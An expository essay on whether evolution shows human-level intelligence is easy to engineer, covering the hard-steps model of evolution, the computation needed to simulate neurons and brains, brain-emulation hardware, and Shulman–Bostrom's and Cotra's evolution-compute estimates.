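Research on birds suggests that they and mammals evolved similar brain circuits separately, but partly from inherited components. In 2025 the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues reported in *Science* that chicks, geckos and mice have similar circuits for processing sensory information, but that the neurons in these circuits form in different brain regions and at different stages of development. They concluded that birds and mammals had evolved advanced sensory processing independently. In the same journal, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues reported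 that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron (cells that make other neurons less likely to spike) with mammals and reptiles.

Those inherited components may have required luck. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Octopuses, crows and humans might likewise have inherited some obscure feature that made large brains possible, and that feature could have been extremely unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom noted that nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, had evolved only once, as far as anyone knew.

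Biologists now dispute whether neurons evolved only once. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of tiny hairs, have neurons, while sponges have none. Yet some genetic studies suggest that the ancestors of comb jellies split from those of all other animals before sponges did. The neuroscientist Leonid Moroz has argued that comb jellies evolved neurons independently, pointing to differences in their genes and chemical signals. Other biologists think that neurons, or cells much like them, evolved once and that sponges lost them. A second origin would be good evidence that neurons are not very hard to evolve. It would be weaker evidence about how hard it is to evolve neurons that can form large brains, since no comb jelly has a large brain.

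No living species other than humans has human-level intelligence, which could mean that the last stretch, from crows to humans, is very hard. But the first species to reach that level may also prevent others from doing so, by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still debate whether modern humans wiped out the Neanderthals. If they did, the Earth may recently have had two species with human-like intelligence, although the two were so closely related that they would hardly count as separate successes.

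### What the timing suggests

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion in 1983, arguing that the timing of our arrival suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. Life has existed for roughly four billion years, and in about another billion the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life. Intelligence therefore took about as long to evolve as the planet stays habitable. This is a strange coincidence, because the evolution of brains has no obvious connection with the aging of stars.

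Carter compared three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than planets become uninhabitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. The two times might be similar, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, since the typical time for intelligence to evolve could be anything from millions of years to trillions of trillions. Or intelligence might typically take far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the rare exceptions would often produce it quite late in their habitable period. Carter thought this third possibility was the best explanation.

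He supposed that a few necessary steps in our evolution were "hard". In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defined a hard step as one whose average waiting time is long compared with the time available. Suppose that *n* such steps must happen in order, and that once its turn comes, step *i* has a small, constant chance *λᵢ* of happening per billion years. The chance of completing them all within *t* billion years is approximately

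P(*t*) ≈ *λ₁λ₂…λₙ* × *tⁿ*/*n*!

With two steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per billion years, about one planet in 80,000 would succeed within five billion years. Among planets that succeed within their habitable lifetime *L*, the fraction that have finished by time *t* is P(*t*)/P(*L*), which equals (*t*/*L*)*ⁿ*. The chances *λᵢ* cancel out, so the timing on successful planets depends on the number of hard steps but not on their difficulty.

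*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) illustrates this selection effect with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so most people fail, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks opened quickly, but the three hard ones took similar times, even though the hardest takes 100 times as long on average as the easiest of the three. Anyone who spent much longer on the hardest lock ran out of time, so we don't hear about them. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

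The time left at the end of the hour has the same distribution as the time spent on each hard lock. On average, *n* hard steps therefore divide a successful planet's habitable lifetime into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which comes after intelligence appears. If humans appeared four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable lifetime, the best estimate is four hard steps. Larger numbers fit less well. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷ of successful planets, or 21 per cent, would have produced intelligence as early as ours did. With 100, the share is about two in ten billion.

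Estimates of the number of hard steps have varied with how long the Earth is assumed to stay habitable. Carter at first allowed one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years in all. Assuming that about a billion habitable years remain, Watson (2008) made a best guess of four, Carter later suggested five or six, and Shulman gave a range of zero to seven in a talk.

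These estimates limit the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Evolution can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps, but a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the timing. The model also makes several recent hard steps unlikely, which helps the case for AI more. If human intelligence was the last of four hard steps, the chance that another occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. Earlier steps, such as the origin of life, may not matter to programmers because they already have working computers.

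The model may not account for two kinds of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that nervous systems evolve easily, but that most early designs can't develop into human-level brains and the first design to appear crowds out the rest. A planet would then get either a good design or a bad one almost at once, so the timing would not show how lucky the Earth had been. The second kind is catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that if disasters can undo progress, hard steps may occur in quick succession on the planets that succeed. They inferred that earlier estimates may be too low and that the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years could include overlooked hard steps.

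### The dispute over rare intelligence

In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four particular steps and estimated how hard each was, whereas Carter had assumed that steps were hard and estimated how many there were. The four steps were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

Their starting assumption, or prior, took almost nothing for granted about how long each step takes on average. It gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from about the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then adjusted these weights using the dates of the four steps on Earth, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a success. The dates ruled out very short average times but, because of the correction, not very long ones.

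After the adjustment, the four-step model gave a 0.03 per cent probability that intelligence has more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. It gave an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

Much of this pessimism came from the prior, which included so many extremely long waiting times that, before using any dates, the model already gave an 82 per cent probability to intelligence having less than a 1 per cent chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discussed this sensitivity. In a three-step version, they would have had to rule out average waits longer than about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance. They considered that limit unreasonably tight given how little anyone knows about these steps. Under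 SIA, their model instead makes intelligence common.

They also tested a version of the model in which the last two steps could not begin until the atmosphere had enough oxygen, which makes both steps look faster. The model still gave a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence was less than one in 10¹². They said that finding a second, independent origin of life would change the result for the origin-of-life step, as would evidence that life began within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable.

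Mills and colleagues questioned whether any of the steps were hard. They examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The main reason for thinking each step improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but a step can look unique for other reasons. Life might have started several times, with all but one lineage dying out and leaving no trace. The first organisms to make a breakthrough might have taken the available food and space before others could repeat it. Organisms might also have destroyed the conditions that made an earlier step possible. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would have prevented life from starting again in the same way.

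The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a second origin could disappear. The parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis descend from bacteria that an ancient cell absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that this had happened twice.

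Mills and colleagues attributed our late arrival to changes in the environment. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach it until about 400 million years ago. Humans could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of the Earth's history. If the air stays breathable for another billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through the period when we could have, and the coincidence that Carter wanted to explain largely disappears. Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely, since otherwise our evolution would still have required luck, in geology rather than biology.

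Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replied that they had left a pattern unexplained. The major steps are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. This pattern is expected if the steps were hard, and would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. The evidence for it is fairly weak, however. Mills and colleagues found gaps of between about 0.5 and 1.4 billion years, depending on which fossils they counted, and with so few steps, many different histories would look roughly even.

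Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combined the two explanations by keeping the hard steps but adding delays while the environment changed. Photosynthesis, for example, began perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If the delays total Δ and the planet's habitable lifetime is *L*, the last of *n* steps occurs on average at (*nL* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). With delays of 1.5 billion years and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. As the hard steps, Watson suggested photosynthesis, probably the origin of eukaryotes, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

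Astronomers may be able to test these views. If Mills and colleagues are right, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, whereas Watson expects telescopes to find almost none. These observations would help settle whether photosynthesis was a hard step, but not whether human intelligence was.

### How much of the premise each view leaves

If Mills and colleagues are right, the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve still mostly holds. On their account, intelligence was likely to evolve once the air had enough oxygen, so the long wait for oxygen is not evidence of how hard it is to design a brain. Even if the oxygen required geological luck, programmers would not need to repeat that luck.

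If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, the premise as Shulman and Bostrom stated it is almost certainly false, because most planets with life never produce intelligence. But intelligence could be this rare because complex cells are rare, even if brains are not hard to evolve. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues included only the origins of life and of eukaryotes, their model still gave only a 4 per cent probability that a planet has a better than 1 per cent chance of completing both steps.

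The argument from problem difficulty can therefore rely on a narrower premise, that human intelligence was not hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed. Under SSA, octopuses and crows support this premise for much of the evolution from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, unless they and we inherited the same lucky design. They don't support it for the last part, which led to human-level intelligence. The timing evidence suggests that this part included at most one hard step, and Watson thinks it included one. If he is right, evolution's success does not show that engineers who had built something as intelligent as a crow could then build something as intelligent as a person.

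## How much computation a neuron and a brain need

The computation needed to rerun evolution or emulate a brain depends on how much it takes to simulate one neuron. Simulating a neuron for one second takes from a few FLOP to more than ten billion, depending on how much of the cell the model includes.

### Models of a single neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is among the simplest that produce spikes. It is a point neuron, so it ignores the cell's shape and follows one quantity, the voltage *u* across the cell's outer membrane:

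*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *R* × *I*(*t*)

Here d*u*/d*t* is how fast the voltage changes, and *u*₀ is the resting voltage. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, more strongly the further away it is. *I*(*t*) is the current arriving from other neurons at time *t*, and the membrane's resistance *R* determines how far a given current moves the voltage. A neuron with a larger time constant *τ* responds more slowly. The equation does not produce spikes, so the model includes a separate rule that when *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and *u* drops to a reset value.

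Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, spikes at −50, resets to −70 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with *R* × *I* equal to 15 millivolts never makes it spike, because the leak stops the rise 5 millivolts short of the threshold. If *R* × *I* is 30 millivolts, the neuron reaches the threshold in 22 milliseconds and spikes about 45 times a second. If it is 40 millivolts, the neuron spikes about 72 times a second.

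A computer solves the equation in small steps of about five operations each. At one step per millisecond, that makes 5,000 FLOP/s, the figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Shulman and Bostrom took a lower figure from the roadmap, about 1,000 FLOP/s for "extremely simple" models, but the difference hardly matters in estimates this rough.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952 and based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid, explains where spikes come from. The membrane contains ion channels, pores that let particular charged atoms through. Sodium flowing in drives the voltage up, and potassium flowing out brings it down again:

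*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − sodium current − potassium current − leak current

*V* is the voltage, *I* is the incoming current, and *C* measures how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The sodium current is *g* × *m*³*h* × (*V* − *E*), where *g* is how easily sodium would flow if every channel were open and *E* is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing. The gating variables *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. When the voltage rises, *m* rises quickly, which lets in more sodium and raises the voltage further. Then *h* falls as the channels shut. The potassium current has a similar form with one slower gate. The threshold and the shape of the spike follow from these equations, so the modeller doesn't have to add them as rules.

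In 1952, it took eight hours to compute a single neural spike on a hand-cranked calculator. A computer needs about 1,200 FLOP to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity, or 1.2 million FLOP/s in real time. This is partly because ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the simulation's time steps have to be short enough to track them.

Multicompartment models also represent the cell's shape. A neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, and the voltage can vary along them. The modeller divides the cell into pieces small enough that the voltage is roughly uniform within each, gives each piece its own channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. Each piece takes about as much computation as a whole Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so a model with 1,000 to 10,000 pieces takes three to four orders of magnitude more.

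Modellers can also simplify further by describing the average activity of a group of neurons without following any single cell. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that such models need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than simple models of individual neurons.

| Model | What it follows | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of neurons | Average activity | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
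| Very simple neuron | One voltage | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and ion channels | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Multicompartment | The same, in thousands of pieces | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The last column multiplies the computation needed for one neuron by the number of neurons in a human brain. It leaves out synapses, which outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one and can account for most of the computation.

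### How much of the detail matters

Dendrites are the main reason to think that point-neuron models are too simple. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread across several branches, so parts of a neuron can behave like small networks. Timing may matter too, because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order of spikes less than five milliseconds apart. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, to be safe, an emulation should track events to within about a millisecond.

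Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complex a neuron with dendrites is. They took a detailed multicompartment model of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and fed it random patterns of input spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which allow nearby inputs on a dendrite to reinforce one another, a single hidden layer was enough.

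The result is good evidence that a point neuron misses much of what such a cell can do, but weaker evidence about how much computation a brain needs. The networks imitated a model of a neuron rather than a living one, and random input may have produced responses that rarely matter for behaviour. A trained network may also use more computation than necessary to reproduce a cell's output. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, mentioned an early version of the work as a reason his own estimates might be too low. Using one such network for every neuron could bring the total to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or ten billion FLOP/s per neuron, which is in the same range as the multicompartment models in the table.

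Other evidence suggests that models needing less computation can do well. In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a model with only two changing quantities. By his count it reproduced 21 features of real neurons' behaviour, against 19 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, with about a hundredth of the computation. But he tested the models only with current entering the cell body, so the comparison does not show whether they capture what dendrites do. Zanichelli and colleagues add that running his model accurately can require much shorter time steps, which removes much of the saving. They also report that two to five compartments are thought to be enough for many purposes, which would make it practical to include dendrites. Models of the whole fruit fly brain built only from point neurons have correctly predicted some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming.

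Chemistry is the level of detail below electricity. About 200 chemical species help change the strength of synapses, though Sandberg and Bostrom noted that many may redundantly do the same few jobs. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover a few microseconds at most, even on the fastest hardware, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

The research group AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates for the whole brain, which ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. An estimate at the bottom of this range was scaled up from the retina's computation. The one at the top assumed that microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape, switch states every nanosecond as part of the brain's computation, which few neuroscientists accept.

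### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate it.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. A process inside a neuron can affect a task only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest. He divided the work into standard signalling between neurons, learning, and everything else.

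Standard signalling has two costs. One arises at synapses. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model of an arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's input, which takes one FLOP. He allowed up to 100 in case more is going on:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

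The other cost is each neuron's "decision" about whether to spike. He allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s, which runs from very simple models to roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley level:

10¹¹ neurons × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Adding the two leaves the range about the same. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within it too, since many of the changes involved are slow and a computer could update them less often. The remaining mechanisms include chemical signals that spread through the tissue and the activity of cells other than neurons. He accepted they might be important but thought they would add little to the total, because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

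The firing rate is one of the less certain numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues cite recordings in which neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus (a region important for memory) typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. A rate of four spikes per second would quadruple the top of the range for synapses. But electrodes easily miss neurons that rarely spike, so the true average could be lower than the recorded rates.

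The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range was too low, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

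He also made an estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, so recognising ten images a second, roughly as people can, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex does much more than sort images into a thousand categories, and the classifiers make mistakes that people don't. Any estimate has to include a guess at how much computation to add for these differences.

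The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If a FLOP does at least as much useful work as one erasure, a computer should not need more than that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider this conclusive, but he found the general line of argument persuasive.

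The communication method uses the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of how much it computes. He mentioned the method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also found it easier to argue that a given speed is enough than that it is necessary. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, fast enough computers have existed for years. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020.

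Finding the right program to run on such a machine takes additional computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

### Why doing the brain's work can cost less than copying it

Carlsmith compared estimating how much computation the brain's tasks require to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, a computer fast enough to model the brain's signalling is fast enough to do the brain's tasks, but another program might do them with less computation.

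In the extreme case of arithmetic, a model brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that took a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers would use 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, where a computer can use one. Nobody has found reductions on this scale for seeing, walking or holding a conversation, which brains do well. But some reduction may still be possible, because evolution had to build the brain from living cells, fit it into a skull, feed it, and keep it working while it grew, and could not start again with a new design. Neurons are also noisy, and many may carry much the same information, so a program might replace a whole group of them with something simpler.

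An emulation cannot take such shortcuts freely, because it has to copy the brain's internal dynamics and not only its abilities.

Estimates also depend on how often synapse updates are counted. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. At a thousand steps per second and one spike per second, that is a thousand updates per spike. This difference explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's central figure and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a network of simple spiking neurons, which is a thousand times higher at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10²² FLOP/s for a detailed electrical model and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry.

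### The hardware for a mouse brain and a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes about 5 to 10 PFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and that simulating a human brain in real time takes about 10 EFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one EFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

These figures come from the web summary of their survey, and the mouse figure is doubtful. The full survey estimates 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron and only about 0.1 PFLOP/s for the whole mouse brain, 50 to 100 times less than the summary's figure. The human figure works out to more than 100 million FLOP/s per neuron. Updating synapses alone could account for that, since 10¹⁴ synapses at ten FLOP per step and 10,000 steps per second would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 10 EFLOP/s.

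The survey estimates the computation needed for two kinds of model. The one that needs less uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily grow stronger or weaker with repeated use. Neither includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation without any such changes to resemble a severely confused person who cannot remember anything new. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to fit a model to data before running it, which varies too much for a general figure.

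Raw computing speed is no longer the obstacle. By the survey's count, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, like the one xAI built in 2024, can in theory exceed 100 EFLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic the estimates assume, which is ten times the human requirement. At that rate, a single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain.

The memory requirement is harder to meet. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing even one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,250 of them. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, an online essay, gives a larger total of roughly 2 petabytes, based on about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses.

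The chips must also read that memory quickly enough. If a simulation has to read one petabyte at every step of a tenth of a millisecond, it must read 10¹⁹ bytes per second. Ten thousand H100s could do the arithmetic for a human brain, but each reads only about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so reading the data would take about three million H100s. Spikes also have to travel through the interconnect, the network that links the chips, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for a spike.

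The imbalance has grown. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of interconnects 1.4-fold. Between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan of 2024, processing speed increased about 42,000 times and memory capacity 540 times.

Software that computes only when a neuron spikes would reduce both problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the computation by several orders of magnitude, since synapses account for most of it. Some chips already work this way. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons, many more than a mouse has. The savings shrink when many neurons spike at once, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to this approach because their voltages change continuously.

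### Simulations as large as a brain

Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, and have simulated a large part of a mouse brain in detail. All of these simulations run slower than real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 seconds |
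| Whole human brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | About 32 seconds |

The mouse simulation has by far the fewest neurons but the most detailed ones. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions built it from multicompartment neurons. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of part of the mouse visual cortex contained about 230,000 neurons, most of them point neurons. The newer model covers the whole cortex, which has only about an eighth of the neurons in the mouse brain. Nobody has a connectome of a mouse cortex, so the team inferred the wiring from other anatomical data.

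The other two simulations use point neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues modelled the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons and helps control movement. They based the numbers and positions of the cells on anatomical studies and connected them at random, with probabilities that depended on distance. The model reproduced activity seen during a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene.

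Lu and colleagues' whole-brain simulation ran on GPUs, the type of chip most often used for AI. It took longer when the neurons spiked more often, and the range in the table covers average rates from 7 to 30 spikes per second, well above what most recordings show. With 16 gigabytes per chip, the cluster had about 224 terabytes of memory, far less than the survey's 1 to 3 petabytes. The model fitted in that memory partly because it had fewer synapses than a real human brain, which is estimated to have 100 to 1,000 trillion, two to twenty times as many.

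Lu and colleagues used brain scans to set their model's density of neurons and the connections between its regions, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person looking at pictures in a scanner. Across the cortex, the simulated and measured signals had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. Many different wirings inside a cube would produce the same signal, so the match doesn't show that the model's individual neurons connect or behave as the person's do.

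## How many neurons a rerun of evolution would have to simulate

The computation needed to rerun evolution depends on how many neurons have existed, for how long, and how much computation it takes to simulate each one. Shulman and Bostrom combined these numbers in a 2012 estimate, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020 from different inputs. They had to use rough counts of insects and worms, because small animals are so numerous that they have nearly all the world's neurons.

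### Why count neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because simulating brains to score them would take most of the computation in a search for intelligence. Almost all organisms are bacteria and similar single-celled life, which have no neurons. About 5 × 10³⁰ of these are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Organisms are also hard to count. The computer scientist Eric Baum guessed that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, but the lower end of his range is smaller than the number of these single-celled organisms alive now.

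Multiplying neurons by time also removes the need to know how long animals live. Simulating one fly for forty days takes as much computation as simulating two flies, one after the other, for twenty days each.

Shulman and Bostrom left out all evolution before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Much of that earlier evolution may have gone into developing the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers don't need to reproduce because computers run on electricity. Baum thought that some of the earlier work does matter for AI, because it organised the genome in a way that helped evolution find good designs later. If he is right, engineers who start from simple nervous systems also need a good way of encoding designs, and the neuron count doesn't include the computation needed to find one.

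### From insects to FLOP/s

The count starts from a 1952 estimate that there are 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Shulman and Bostrom chose insects because they make up most of the animal mass on land, with ants alone contributing 15 to 20 per cent. They gave every insect the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons = 10²⁴ neurons

This figure is deliberately high. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying the insect total by ten to allow for all other animals, including birds, mammals and tiny crustaceans called copepods, gave an estimate of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

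To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. That is equivalent to simulating a billion times as many neurons in real time:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons

The last step is to multiply by the computation each neuron requires. The least demanding models that Shulman and Bostrom considered, which simulate groups of neurons, need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and the most detailed need about 10¹⁰. The rerun would therefore require between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

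Shulman and Bostrom printed a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end doesn't. It would need a model that uses a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron, or one operation every 17 minutes, and all of their models use more than that. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude that group models save without first adding the three that a simple neuron model requires, since this would turn 10³⁴ into 10³¹.

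The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of progress in computing would not be enough. They noted that computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, a rate of 15 orders of magnitude per century. Japan's K computer, which they took as the fastest of its day, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a century at that rate would bring computers to about 10³¹ FLOP/s. That speed nearly reaches the lower end of the range they printed, but it is a thousand times too slow for the lower end that their inputs imply.

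### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made six estimates of the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each estimate is tied to a biological quantity. The largest, the evolution anchor, sets the compute needed equal to all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history.

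Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes Cotra's derivation in full. Its first input is the time since nervous systems first evolved. Cotra dated them to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life, because nearly all animals have neurons. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶.

The second input is the amount of computation going on at any moment. Here she used nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. She cited an estimate of between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes alive today, took 10²¹, and assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s:

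10²¹ nematodes × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She assumed that our average ancestor was roughly like a nematode, because large brains do not add much to the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people. Tiny animals have probably always been about as common as they are now.

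Her figures imply about 33 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 300 neurons but about 12,000 FLOP/s for each human neuron, mostly because human neurons have far more synapses. She allowed about 1.6 FLOP/s per synapse for the worm and between 1 and 10 for the human.

Leaving out insects may matter more. A fruit fly has 50 million synapses. At 1 FLOP/s per synapse, 10¹⁹ insects with fruit fly brains would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, fifty times as much as Cotra's nematodes. But if the typical insect has only a few thousand neurons, insects and nematodes would contribute about equally.

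According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent. She gave a combined 65 per cent to three estimates based on scaling up artificial neural networks, with medians between about 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP. She gave 10 per cent to an estimate based on the size of the human genome and 5 per cent to one based on how much a human brain computes as a person grows up. She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

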